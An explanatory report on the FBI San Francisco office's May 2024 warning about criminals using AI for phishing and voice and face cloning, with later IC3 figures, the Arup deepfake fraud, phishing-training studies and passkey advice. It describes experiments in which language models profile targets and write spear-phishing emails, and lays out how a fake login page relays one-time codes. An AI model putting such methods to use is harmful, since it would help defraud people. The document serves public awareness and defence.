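# The FBI San Francisco warning of May 2024 on criminals using AI

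## What led to the warning and what it said

On Wednesday 8 May 2024, the San Francisco field office of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned the public that criminals were using artificial intelligence (AI) to deceive people and companies. It singled out phishing and the cloning of voices and faces. Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from a trusted sender in order to obtain money, passwords or data. Cloning means using AI to produce speech or video that imitates a real person, usually called a deepfake. Both are forms of social engineering, which means getting into accounts or obtaining money by deceiving people rather than by breaking software.

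Robert Tripp, the special agent in charge, spoke for the office. He had worked on white-collar crime in St. Louis and then, from 2006, on international mass-marketing fraud in Washington, according to Neavling, in *FBI Names Robert K. Tripp Special Agent in Charge*. The office issued the warning during the RSA Conference, a large annual cybersecurity conference in San Francisco. Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general and second-ranking official in the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, was also in the city that week. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Readout of Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco’s Trip to California* (2024) records a keynote conversation on AI as "The Ultimate Double-Edged Sword", in which Monaco stressed that existing laws were a firm foundation for dealing with the misuse of AI.

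The San Francisco office probably chose the date because of the conference rather than a sudden change in crime. A year later, it used the same week to warn about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays (HSToday, *FBI San Francisco Warns of Escalating Ransomware Threats*, 2025). It has also timed a warning about AI in romance scams to Valentine's Day (Washington Examiner, *FBI warns AI playing growing role in romance scams*).

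### What a field office's warning is

The FBI runs its investigations through field offices in large cities. Agents there also assess local and regional crime threats and work with partners, according to the FBI's *Map of Field Offices*, an archived page from 2011. When a field office warns the public, it issues a press statement telling residents and businesses what agents are worried about and what to do. The statement goes out through local newspapers and trade sites.

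National alerts on fraud usually come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which has taken complaints from victims since 2000. The FBI says the centre's job is to analyse them and pass the results to police and the public. Its alerts are more systematic than a field office's statement. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a numbered alert issued seven months after the San Francisco warning, sorted the problem into text, images, audio and video and gave 17 examples of how criminals use them. The bureau also issues national warnings about other kinds of AI crime. The most recent, on 5 December 2026, was about attacks on government agencies and companies, as Skinner reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

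These warnings are not law, so they create no offence and put no duty on companies. A field office can tell the public how courts might treat the use of AI, but it cannot lengthen anyone's sentence.

### Two years of earlier statements

An FBI agent in Texas had already warned about criminals' use of voice cloning in 2022, according to a podcast from AARP, the American association for older people. The podcast also included the story of Jennifer DeStefano, who heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing and calling for help on the phone. The daughter was safe at home, and DeStefano paid nothing. The presenter conceded that the evidence for computer-generated voices in scams was still only "scattered anecdotes".

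The bureau had stronger evidence for a national alert on deepfakes used for extortion, because victims were reporting them. *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, which the FBI published in June 2023, described criminals who took ordinary photographs from social media, turned them into sexual images and threatened to send these to the victim's family and friends. They often wanted money. The bureau had seen an "uptick" in such reports as of April 2023 but gave no figure.

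A month later, in July 2023, a senior FBI official briefed journalists by telephone on AI and crime more broadly. Fox News reported that the official called AI a "force multiplier" for criminals, useful for writing malicious code and convincing phishing emails. Much of the call concerned foreign governments and the theft of AI technology. On fraud, the official said criminals were applying the new tools to old schemes. CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public* quotes the official's examples, including ransom demands that seem to come from relatives, attempts to get past banks' security checks and fraud against the elderly. The bureau had seen most of the activity in schemes like these.

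It is less clear how much evidence lay behind the briefing, and reports of it differ slightly. According to The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*, the official gave no specific examples of AI-assisted hacking and said that the bureau had not brought any AI-related case to court. Fox News reported that the official did give an example: AI-generated websites, some with more than a million followers, that infected visitors' computers. It said the official was unaware of any prosecutions over that activity, although agents were investigating it.

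By the spring of 2024 the FBI was already making statements similar to those Tripp's office would make in May. In March, Stinson (2024), in *FBI warns against misuse of artificial intelligence*, quoted the bureau on a faked "call from the CEO" that persuades a finance officer to make a bank transfer, and on a faked call from a relative in danger. The FBI added that fraud is fraud "regardless of the means", so prosecutors needed no new law to charge it. On 3 April Cynthia Kaiser, deputy assistant director of the FBI's cyber division, told a privacy conference in Washington that AI was making fraudulent emails more convincing and reducing the work an attack required. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Accelerating Cybercriminal Activity and Defenses, FBI Says* (2024), Kaiser also said that AI gave criminals better ways to hide a break-in, which the press reports of the May warning do not mention.

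### The Hong Kong video call

Between the July 2023 briefing and the spring of 2024, a very expensive example of criminals using AI became public. In mid-January 2024, an employee in the finance department of a multinational company's Hong Kong branch received a message about a secret transaction, seemingly from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee had doubts, but then joined a video conference and saw the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. Only a check with head office revealed the fraud. Everyone else on the call had been fake, Hong Kong police told Kong for *‘Everyone looked real’*, a detailed early report from February.

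The fraudsters prepared the fake footage in advance from YouTube video and audio of the real executives, so the figures on the screen did not converse with the victim, according to the police account in Hong Kong Free Press (2024). According to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext after the false executive had given the instruction, then sent the remaining payment orders by instant message.

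AI supplied the faces and voices in the recording. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the Hong Kong police, told The Standard that it was enough because subordinates do not usually interrupt their superiors, and a boss who claims to be very busy and leaves at once gives them no chance to ask questions. The fraudsters also sent emails and WhatsApp messages and held one-to-one video calls, so each channel seemed to confirm the others.

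When the FBI's San Francisco office issued its warning, the public knew how much money had been stolen but not which company had lost it. The engineering and design firm Arup identified itself as the victim nine days later, on 17 May. "We can confirm that fake voices and images were used," its spokesperson told Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, adding that the company's internal systems had not been compromised. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, later called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*. It was a business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send a payment. In this case, the criminals also used a video call to overcome the employee's doubts.

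The Arup fraud proved that criminals could use cloning to steal a very large sum, but not that such thefts were common. Hong Kong's police had kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023, and by the end of May 2024 they had recorded three cases: the Arup fraud, a loan scheme worth HK$200,000, or a thousandth of the Arup loss, and an attempt on 20 May, after the San Francisco warning, in which a fake chief financial officer told an employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million. Press reports of the FBI warning do not mention the Arup fraud, and it is unknown whether the fraud helped prompt the warning.

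### What the office claimed

The longest quotations from the warning come from KnowBe4, which sells security training and so has a commercial interest in the subject. These quotations match what local outlets such as Redwood City Pulse printed that week.

The office's broadest claim was that AI strengthens schemes criminals already use and "increases cyber-attack speed, scale, and automation". A fraudster who once wrote each message by hand can now produce many in the same time, and software can handle part of the exchange with a victim. This is almost the same as the July 2023 position, and Kaiser's remark about reduced labour is the same idea from the attacker's side. It is the easiest of the office's claims to accept without figures, since anyone who has used a chatbot has seen how fast it writes.

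The office also said that criminals use both "publicly available and custom-made AI tools". Publicly available tools include ordinary chatbots. Custom-made tools are presumably ones that criminals build or adapt for the purpose, though the quoted text does not define the term or name a product. A company that offers a public chatbot can refuse a request or close an account, but it cannot control a tool that somebody else built for fraud.

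On phishing, the office said that AI-written messages are tailored to specific recipients and contain "proper grammar and spelling", which makes deception and data theft more likely to succeed. Bad spelling used to give many phishing messages away, especially when the sender was writing in a foreign language, and AI removes that clue. Tailoring makes recipients more likely to trust a message and act before checking it, because a mention of the right colleague or a real project makes it look like routine work. Security specialists call phishing aimed at one recipient in this way spear phishing. These messages used to take criminals time to research and write, which limited how many people could receive them. If AI reduces that work, criminals can send careful messages to people who would once have received only clumsy ones. The office gave no success rates, however, so its claim about likelihood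 was a judgement.

The office's strongest claim was that criminals were increasingly imitating "family members, co-workers, or business partners" in audio and video of "unprecedented realism" to obtain sensitive information or get someone to approve a fraudulent payment. Most people treat a familiar voice as proof of who is speaking. When the cloned voice is a relative's, as in the call that DeStefano described, fear also makes the listener less likely to check. A request from a cloned manager carries authority, and one from a cloned business partner can look like a routine payment to a company the victim's employer already pays. The Hong Kong fraud suggests that a clone need not be perfect, as long as it briefly convinces someone who has a reason not to challenge it.

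Tripp described the possible harm as "devastating financial losses, reputational damage, and compromise of sensitive data". Piedmont Exedra's *FBI warns against the ‘escalating threat’ of cyber criminals using AI* also included these words.

### The advice, the sentencing line and the missing numbers

The advice was short, and most of it would have suited a warning about phishing from before the AI boom:

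- Be wary of urgent messages that ask for money or for login details.
- Businesses should look into technical means of reducing the number of phishing emails and texts that reach their staff.
- They should also train employees regularly, and teach them to verify that a message is authentic, above all when it asks for sensitive information or a payment.
- Use multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password.

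The office also directed people to IC3 for information and to report incidents, according to CyberMaterial's *FBI Warns of AI-Enhanced Cybercrime Threat* (2024). Stinson reported that in March the FBI had advised families to agree on a "challenge phrase" to test a caller who sounds like a relative. This is the only measure in these statements designed specifically for a cloned voice, and it is absent from the press accounts of the May warning.

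The office also said that crimes committed with AI may be subject to sentencing enhancements, which are rules that raise a sentence or its recommended range because of how someone committed the crime. This was consistent with a policy Monaco had already announced for federal prosecutors. The press reports cited here omitted the statement about enhancements and covered only the threat and the advice.

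They also do not count complaints, total the losses or name a case. Brevity may partly explain this, but the national alerts of June 2023 and December 2024 give no totals either, even though the bureau runs the centre that collects victims' reports. The office called the threat "escalating" and said that criminals were "increasingly" cloning voices and faces, but a reader in May 2024 had only the bureau's word for this trend.

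## How far the threat grew, from May 2024 to the end of 2026

For almost two years after the warning, nobody could check the word "escalating" against complaints to the FBI, because IC3 did not record whether a crime involved AI. It began to do so for 2025, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, was the first to include a section on AI. IC3 counted 22,364 AI-related complaints for the year, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints it received and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

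Online crime as a whole was growing. IC3 received 859,532 complaints in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, and total losses rose by 26% in 2025. But without a count of AI-related complaints for 2024, these figures cannot show whether AI's share rose too.

The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, account for most of the difference. Without them, the averages are about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

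### Mostly investment scams

Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. Typically, a fraudster befriends someone online, moves the conversation to a messaging app and persuades the victim to pay into a fake trading platform. The FBI says fraudsters mainly use AI chat tools to carry on thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, and AI-generated videos to show celebrities or chief executives endorsing the scheme.

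The San Francisco office had put its stress elsewhere, on phishing and on imitations of relatives, colleagues and business partners. The IC3 figures for 2025 show how little of the recorded money was lost in those ways:

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
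| Tech support scams | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance scams and false calls from relatives | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing | 803 | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

Phishing, business email compromise and the romance category together account for about $60 million, or 7% of the AI-related total. The phishing figure is probably too low, because IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type. If a phishing email leads to a false payment order, IC3 may well record the complaint as business email compromise.

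Losses in the 135 cases of business email compromise averaged about $224,000. The Arup fraud alone took almost as much as all of them together. One more theft of that size would have nearly doubled the category's total, so the total is a poor measure of how common such frauds are.

Calls like the one Jennifer DeStefano received appear in the romance category. The FBI labels them "distress" scams and puts the losses at just over $5 million. It says criminals have begun to imitate other relatives and close friends, in a wider range of supposed emergencies.

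In some employment scams, an applicant uses a faked voice in the online interview, sometimes with lip movements that do not match the sound. The press reports of the May warning do not mention this use of cloning. The applicant generally wants to get into the employer's computer network, so the money lost is a poor measure of the harm.

Complainants aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported $352 million in losses, or 39% of the total.

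### How a complaint comes to count as AI-related

IC3's AI label is very broad because it applies to any complaint whose information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and adjust the losses, but the definition does not require evidence that the criminal used AI.

This could make the total too low, because victims who do not notice AI have no reason to mention it. Readers cannot tell from a well-written email whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and the FBI warned in July 2026 that a cloned voice and a real one "can sound nearly identical". Many victims also report nothing. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's estimates for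 AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's figures, so it seems to have adjusted for unreported crime in general, not for AI that victims failed to spot.

The FBI makes a weaker argument for an undercount. It compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams and concludes that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. But the gap would look the same if most of these fraudsters did not use AI. The bureau says criminal groups in Southeast Asia largely run cryptocurrency investment scams, the costliest kind, with the forced labor of trafficked people. Some of those workers surely use chatbots, but the complaints cannot show how many.

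The total could also be too high. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" platform would probably mention AI, even if the fraudsters used none. A victim may wrongly suspect that a caller's voice was computer-generated. And when a criminal did use AI, IC3 counts the whole loss, including money the victim would have lost to an ordinary version of the same scam.

The tables by crime type cover only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses, although the AI label is supposed to be available only after someone selects a crime type. The other 8,868 complaints could change the ranking of the smaller categories, but investment scams would remain far ahead in losses.

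An undercount seems more likely than an overcount, mainly because AI-written text is hard to recognize. Still, the $893 million measures losses in cases where AI came up, whether or not AI caused them.

### Does AI make phishing more convincing?

Researchers can test this claim more directly by sending people harmless phishing emails and counting how many click on the link. Two months before the San Francisco warning, Heiding, Park and their colleagues reported such a test on 112 participants in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). Generic phishing emails drew clicks from 19–28% of participants, and emails by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, from 30–44%. Emails that people wrote by hand, following a set of rules for exploiting mental shortcuts, drew 69–79%. So by the time of the warning, there was already evidence that AI could improve on ordinary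 phishing, but a skilled person could still write much more effective emails.

By December 2024, the gap had closed in a new experiment. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and offered a $5 gift card or donation as a reward. Participants agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would be phishing or that their clicks would be tracked.

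They randomly divided the participants into four groups. One received an ordinary phishing email and another an email by human experts. For the remaining two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a personal message, with human help in one of the groups. The click rates were:

- 12% for the ordinary phishing email
- 54% for the experts' email
- 54% for the fully automated AI emails
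- 56% for the AI emails with human help

The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

The difference between 12% and 54% is large enough to take seriously even in a small study. The tie between AI and the experts is much less certain, because with about 25 people in a group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The comparison was also uneven, since the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tailored each message to its recipient. The experts' rate was well below the 69–79% for handmade emails in the earlier study, which is partly why AI matched it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of this experiment, with the same participants and click rates, so it adds no new evidence.

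The best recent evidence comes from a much larger experiment, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented in August 2026. It had about 7,700 participants, all employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, according to FAME Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). The researchers started with only email addresses. Their software searched for each address, collected public information about the person and had a language model write a tailored email. These emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. Each cost roughly three US cents, according to the training company Phishing Tackle.

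This supports the San Francisco office's warning about tailored messages and scale. But it mainly shows how effective personal detail is, which a human fraudster can also use. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites another large study, which tested 9,000 people at a large university with emails that seemed to come from inside the institution. The AI-written emails were as effective as those by communications professionals, but no more so.

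AI probably helps criminals mainly by lowering their costs. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. That figure comes from an economic model, not from criminals' accounts.

These experiments are a limited guide to real crime. They took place at universities, and after clicking, a victim must still type in a password or send money for the theft to succeed. They also tested emails that reached an inbox. Heiding and colleagues had to keep rewriting their ordinary phishing email because email programs blocked it, and found that an AI model could identify 97% of 363 phishing emails. The model wrongly flagged no genuine emails, but the test included only 18. For ethical reasons, some researchers avoid sending deceptive emails to real targets. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants instead rated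 how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails looked, which tests whether a message seems plausible but not whether people act on it.

### Help for novices

Cynthia Kaiser had spoken for the FBI's cyber division on AI in April 2024. Two years later, as a senior vice president at the security firm Halcyon, Kaiser was fairly sceptical of the most alarming claims. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Kaiser said at that year's RSA Conference that the threat still centered on a "wannabe, novice group" using AI to become more effective, and that skilled attackers would gain less in the near future.

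Kaiser gave the example of criminals who used AI at every stage of making a ransomware attack but forgot to include a way to unlock the files. The attack could still destroy a victim's data, and even the criminals could not restore it. Kaiser did not think such crude attacks would be hard to block one at a time, but warned that their number was "about to increase substantially" and would exhaust the people defending companies' networks.

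The phishing experiments fit this view reasonably well. AI matched professional writers in the largest direct comparison, which is a much bigger gain for someone who writes badly than for someone who already writes well. But Kaiser, whose firm sells protection against ransomware, was forecasting the near future, not reporting how skilled attackers used the stronger models that came out later in the year.

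### False FBI officials and cloned candidates

In July 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were imitating its own staff. AI-generated videos on a social media platform showed a senior FBI leader urging people to file complaints on a copy of IC3's website. The fake form asked for a name, telephone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss, then gave the visitor a reference number and promised that someone would be in touch. This gave the fraudsters contact details for people who had already lost money, and they could then offer to recover it.

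The alert also said that scammers generate video for live calls in which they pose as company executives or police officers, whereas the Hong Kong fraudsters had used recorded footage.

On 15 October, three weeks before the midterm elections, the FBI warned in *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) that scammers were using AI to produce realistic voices, images and messages imitating candidates, campaigns and people the victim trusts. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) led with the cloned voices, but the alert was mostly about familiar schemes: donations to false political committees, campaign merchandise that never arrives, and fake voter registration pages that collect personal data. The alert updated one from the 2024 election.

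Neither alert gave the number of people deceived by the fakes. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints about government impersonation of all kinds, with more than $1.6 billion in losses, between January 2025 and July 2026. Most of these scams began with an unsolicited telephone call. In 2025, fewer than 1% of complaints about government impersonation mentioned AI, though some victims may not have noticed it.

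The press reports of the May 2024 warning do not mention AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps with other software. The San Francisco office had said that AI increases the "automation" of cyberattacks, but its examples all involved deceiving people, which an agent that finds a weakness in a company's software may not need to do. By 2026 attackers were connecting AI tools to outside services so that the tools could do parts of an intrusion, according to Cybersecurity Dive's report on Kaiser's talk. In October the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US government networks, warned election officials and voters about possible AI-powered cyberattacks, as EconoTimes reported in *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026).

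## How the advice has held up

Much of the May 2024 advice depended on people noticing an urgent tone, a suspicious email or a request that needed checking. Later evidence more strongly supports measures that still work after a criminal has fooled someone.

### Urgent requests

The advice to be wary of urgent messages suits fake calls from relatives and fake orders from bosses, because both depend on the victim acting before checking. It is free to follow, but it does not help against scam messages that don't rush the victim.

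*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 13,000 test phishing emails sent to about 1,300 employees of a European holding company during 2024. Urgent wording made no measurable difference to whether people fell for the emails. Those that appealed to helpfulness or seemed to come from inside the company were slightly more effective. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organization. A fake notice of a suspended account drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while a message about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%.

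Perhaps people have learned to distrust alarming messages. If so, the advice has partly worked, and criminals have a reason to write about more routine subjects. The advice also comes late for victims of investment scams, the largest source of recorded AI-related losses, because those fraudsters usually befriend people before mentioning money.

### Filters

A filter removes a message before anyone has to judge it. The San Diego researchers saw this happen by accident. Organizations that test their staff normally set their email system to let the test messages through, but for one group in each of two months, someone set up that exception incorrectly, and Microsoft's Office 365 quarantined nearly all of the test emails.

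Those emails came from a commercial template library, so they may have been easier to recognize than a message AI wrote for one person. A company's email filter also cannot stop phone calls or messages to an employee's private WhatsApp account, and the Hong Kong fraudsters did not rely on email alone.

### Training

Employers usually train staff to spot phishing by testing them with a fake phishing email. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page of advice. Ho and colleagues ran the most informative trial of this method, with 19,789 employees and eight rounds of emails between January and October 2023. They randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of advice after clicking, and the fifth saw only an error page.

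The trained groups' failure rate was on average just 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The choice of email affected the failure rate far more. By the eighth round, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

One reason is that few people read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but never finished it, though the people who finish may simply be more careful. With static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. The organization also required a yearly security course, but how recently employees had taken it made no significant difference.

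The trial covered one organization and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. It also used ordinary templates, so it cannot show how training performs against AI-written messages. But other large field studies give little reason for optimism:

- Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), gave voluntary training to half of the participants at a large company. In the trained half, 801 people fell for two or more emails, against 647 in the untrained half.
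- Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. They estimated that clicking and then seeing the advice made people between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next test. Pages that explained the emotional tricks involved, or urged people to report suspicious emails, could largely remove this effect. The researchers used statistical adjustments, not random assignment, so the estimate is less secure than San Diego's.
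- *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller study by Lain and other colleagues, found that training could make employees overconfident and that rewards did not help. According to Ho and colleagues, it did find a small benefit, but emails that merely warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well.

The training industry disagrees. In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which supplied San Diego's yearly course, called such studies limited and said none of them tests training done the way the company recommends. Grimes said customers who test their staff at least once a month see clicks fall from more than 30% to under 5%, but conceded, "I certainly have a bias." His objection about frequency is weak, since the San Diego employees were tested roughly once a month. His better point is that some phishing will always get past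 filters, so employees need to know what to do with it.

KnowBe4 (2026) reported similar figures from 14.8 million users, with 33.2% likely to fall for phishing before training and 4.2% after a year. The announcement mentions no untrained comparison group. Without one, the drop could have occurred because the test emails got easier, or because employees or customers who did badly left. At San Diego, switching from the vacation email to the account notice would have produced a drop of the same size, 29 percentage points, without any training.

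In a study by Tóth and colleagues, who do not work for a training company, employees who failed a test had to complete a short course before resuming work. The monthly failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But this study had no untrained group either, and its emails varied widely in difficulty. The researchers also stressed that about 70% of those who failed once never failed again. But if employees learned nothing and each had a constant 5% chance of failing each of ten tests, nearly 80% of those who failed would still do so only once.

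Training employees to spot phishing seems to help a little at best. The San Diego trial did not test whether training gets employees to report attacks faster, which could protect their colleagues. It also did not test whether employees can learn a fixed procedure for checking payments, which is closer to the FBI's advice that businesses teach verification.

### Can people hear a cloned voice?

Verification can mean examining the message itself or checking with the supposed sender through another channel. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested how well people can identify cloned voices by listening. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs and recruited 604 listeners online.

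About half of the listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. They rarely gave that answer for two different people with similar voices, so they were not just answering "same" to everything.

The other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone with this accuracy would accept about 39 of every 100 cloned calls and wrongly suspect about 33 of every 100 genuine ones. A person who gets that many false alarms will soon stop acting on them.

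These listeners were concentrating and knew that some voices were fake. A frightened parent has neither advantage but does know the child's voice, whereas the experiment used strangers' voices. Earlier studies, which used less advanced cloning, reported accuracy of 70–80%.

Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge, so the researchers suggested asking a caller open-ended questions. They advised against relying on background noise, which many listeners mentioned as a clue but which made no significant difference to their accuracy. The digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, also rule out voice recognition as a way to log in.

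People who follow the advice to watch for something odd can still catch a careless fake, but they may also assume a call is safe because nothing about it seems odd.

### What the FBI added in December 2024

The FBI's national alert of 3 December 2024, published through IC3, was much more specific than the San Francisco warning. It described what criminals do with each kind of AI output:

- **Text:** translating messages, filling false social media profiles and running chatbots on fraudulent websites
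- **Images:** forging identity documents, or making photographs to convince a victim that an online contact is real
- **Audio:** imitating a relative in trouble, or imitating a customer to get into a bank account
- **Video:** posing as an executive or police officer in a live call

The FBI also repeated its March 2024 advice that families agree on a secret word or phrase. Cloning a relative's voice does not reveal the word. The word works only if the family agreed on it beforehand, kept it private and insists on hearing it even when the caller claims to be too upset to remember it.

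For calls that seem to come from a bank or another organization, the alert recommended hanging up, looking up the organization's contact details and calling it directly. The same method works for a relative whose number is already in the phone, however good the voice clone is, because the second call goes to the real person. But calling a number that the caller supplied verifies nothing, and a careless search may lead to a fraudulent website.

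Calling back on the correct number can fail after a SIM swap, in which a criminal persuades the phone company to transfer someone's number to a SIM card the criminal controls. Calling back also cannot help when the scammer is the person the victim means to reach, such as a false friend in an investment scam.

The same alert told people to look for distorted hands, unrealistic teeth and inaccurate shadows, and to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words. This advice has held up less well. By July 2026 the FBI was warning that real and cloned voices could sound almost the same.

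### Multi-factor authentication

A second proof of identity protects an account when a criminal has only the password. The May warning, as Redwood City Pulse reported it, recommended multi-factor authentication without distinguishing between its forms. Yet the differences were already well known. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had ranked them in *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022), with codes sent by text message or voice call at the bottom, as a last resort. Codes from an app ranked higher, but a criminal can still obtain one through phishing:

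1. The criminal sends an employee a link to a copy of the company's login page.
2. The employee enters a username and password, and the criminal enters them on the real site.
3. The real site asks for a code, so the copy asks the employee for one too.
4. The employee types in the code. The criminal passes it on before it expires and gets into the account.

A genuine site accepts each code only once, but here the criminal is the one who uses it. NIST explains in its guidelines that typing in a code does not tie it to a specific login session, so an impostor can relay it. An employee can also read a code aloud to a caller using a colleague's cloned voice.

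A passkey, a login key stored on the user's phone, computer or security device, closes this gap. When the user sets one up, the device creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the site. At each login the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. The device ties the private key to the site's real web address. If the user follows a link to a copy of the site at another address, the device has no key for that address, so the impostor gets nothing to pass on. The user never sees the private key, so they cannot type it in or read it out.

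NIST calls a login phishing-resistant only if it protects the user's secrets "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. In *USDA Stops Credential Phishing with FIDO Authentication*, CISA similarly said that FIDO, the family of standards behind passkeys, keeps attackers out of an account even if staff believe a phishing message and do as it asks. This assumes that the site has no weaker login method, such as a texted code, which the criminal could ask for instead.

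Official advice has moved toward passkeys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026), recommends them wherever a service supports them and two-step verification elsewhere. CISA still considers any form of multi-factor authentication better than none. The San Francisco office's advice was therefore sound but incomplete.

All of these methods protect accounts. They do nothing when the rightful user logs in and sends money to a criminal.

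### A false finance director

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email that appears to come from the finance director, about a secret acquisition. Ten minutes later, a caller using a clone of the director's voice asks the clerk to send $400,000 to a new account within the hour.

A filter might have removed the email if it came from a lookalike address, leaving the caller without a cover story. If the criminal had broken into the director's real mailbox, the filter would have had few signs of fraud to detect. A passkey on that mailbox could have prevented the break-in days earlier if the criminal got in through phishing.

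Once the clerk answers the telephone, listening for flaws in the voice is unreliable. The urgency and the new account are better clues because they are present however good the voice is. They should prompt the clerk to hang up and call the director on the number in the staff directory. The real director knows nothing about the payment, so the fraud ends before any money moves.

If the director does not answer, the payment has to wait. Managers need to make that rule explicit, since a clerk may otherwise be afraid to delay an executive. The clerk's passkey would not prevent a fraudulent payment, because the bank would see a genuine employee approving it.

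At Arup, the employee checked with head office only after sending the money. Checking before the first transfer would probably have prevented the entire loss.

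## What became of the statement on longer sentences

The San Francisco office said that crimes committed with AI may bring longer sentences. FBI agents investigate crimes, but federal prosecutors bring charges and recommend sentences, and judges set them. The statement was based on a policy that Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco had announced at the University of Oxford on 14 February 2024, twelve weeks before the warning.

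### Monaco's promise

In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, Monaco said, "Like a firearm, AI can also enhance the danger of a crime." American courts have long punished gun crimes more severely, and Monaco wanted the same approach to AI. Prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences, where the rules allowed, for offences that the misuse of AI had made "significantly more dangerous". If the existing rules fell short, the Department would seek to change them. Monaco returned to the subject on 7 March at a white-collar crime conference in San Francisco, according to *How Harsher Penalties For AI Crimes May Work In Practice* (VonCannon, 2024).

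The comparison with firearms is only partly convincing. A gun makes almost any crime more likely to end in a death, whereas AI's contribution varies widely. It might clone a voice that a fraud could not have succeeded without, or it might correct the spelling in an email. Monaco's condition that AI must make the crime significantly more dangerous was a sensible way to handle this, since it would cover the cloned voice but probably not the corrected spelling.

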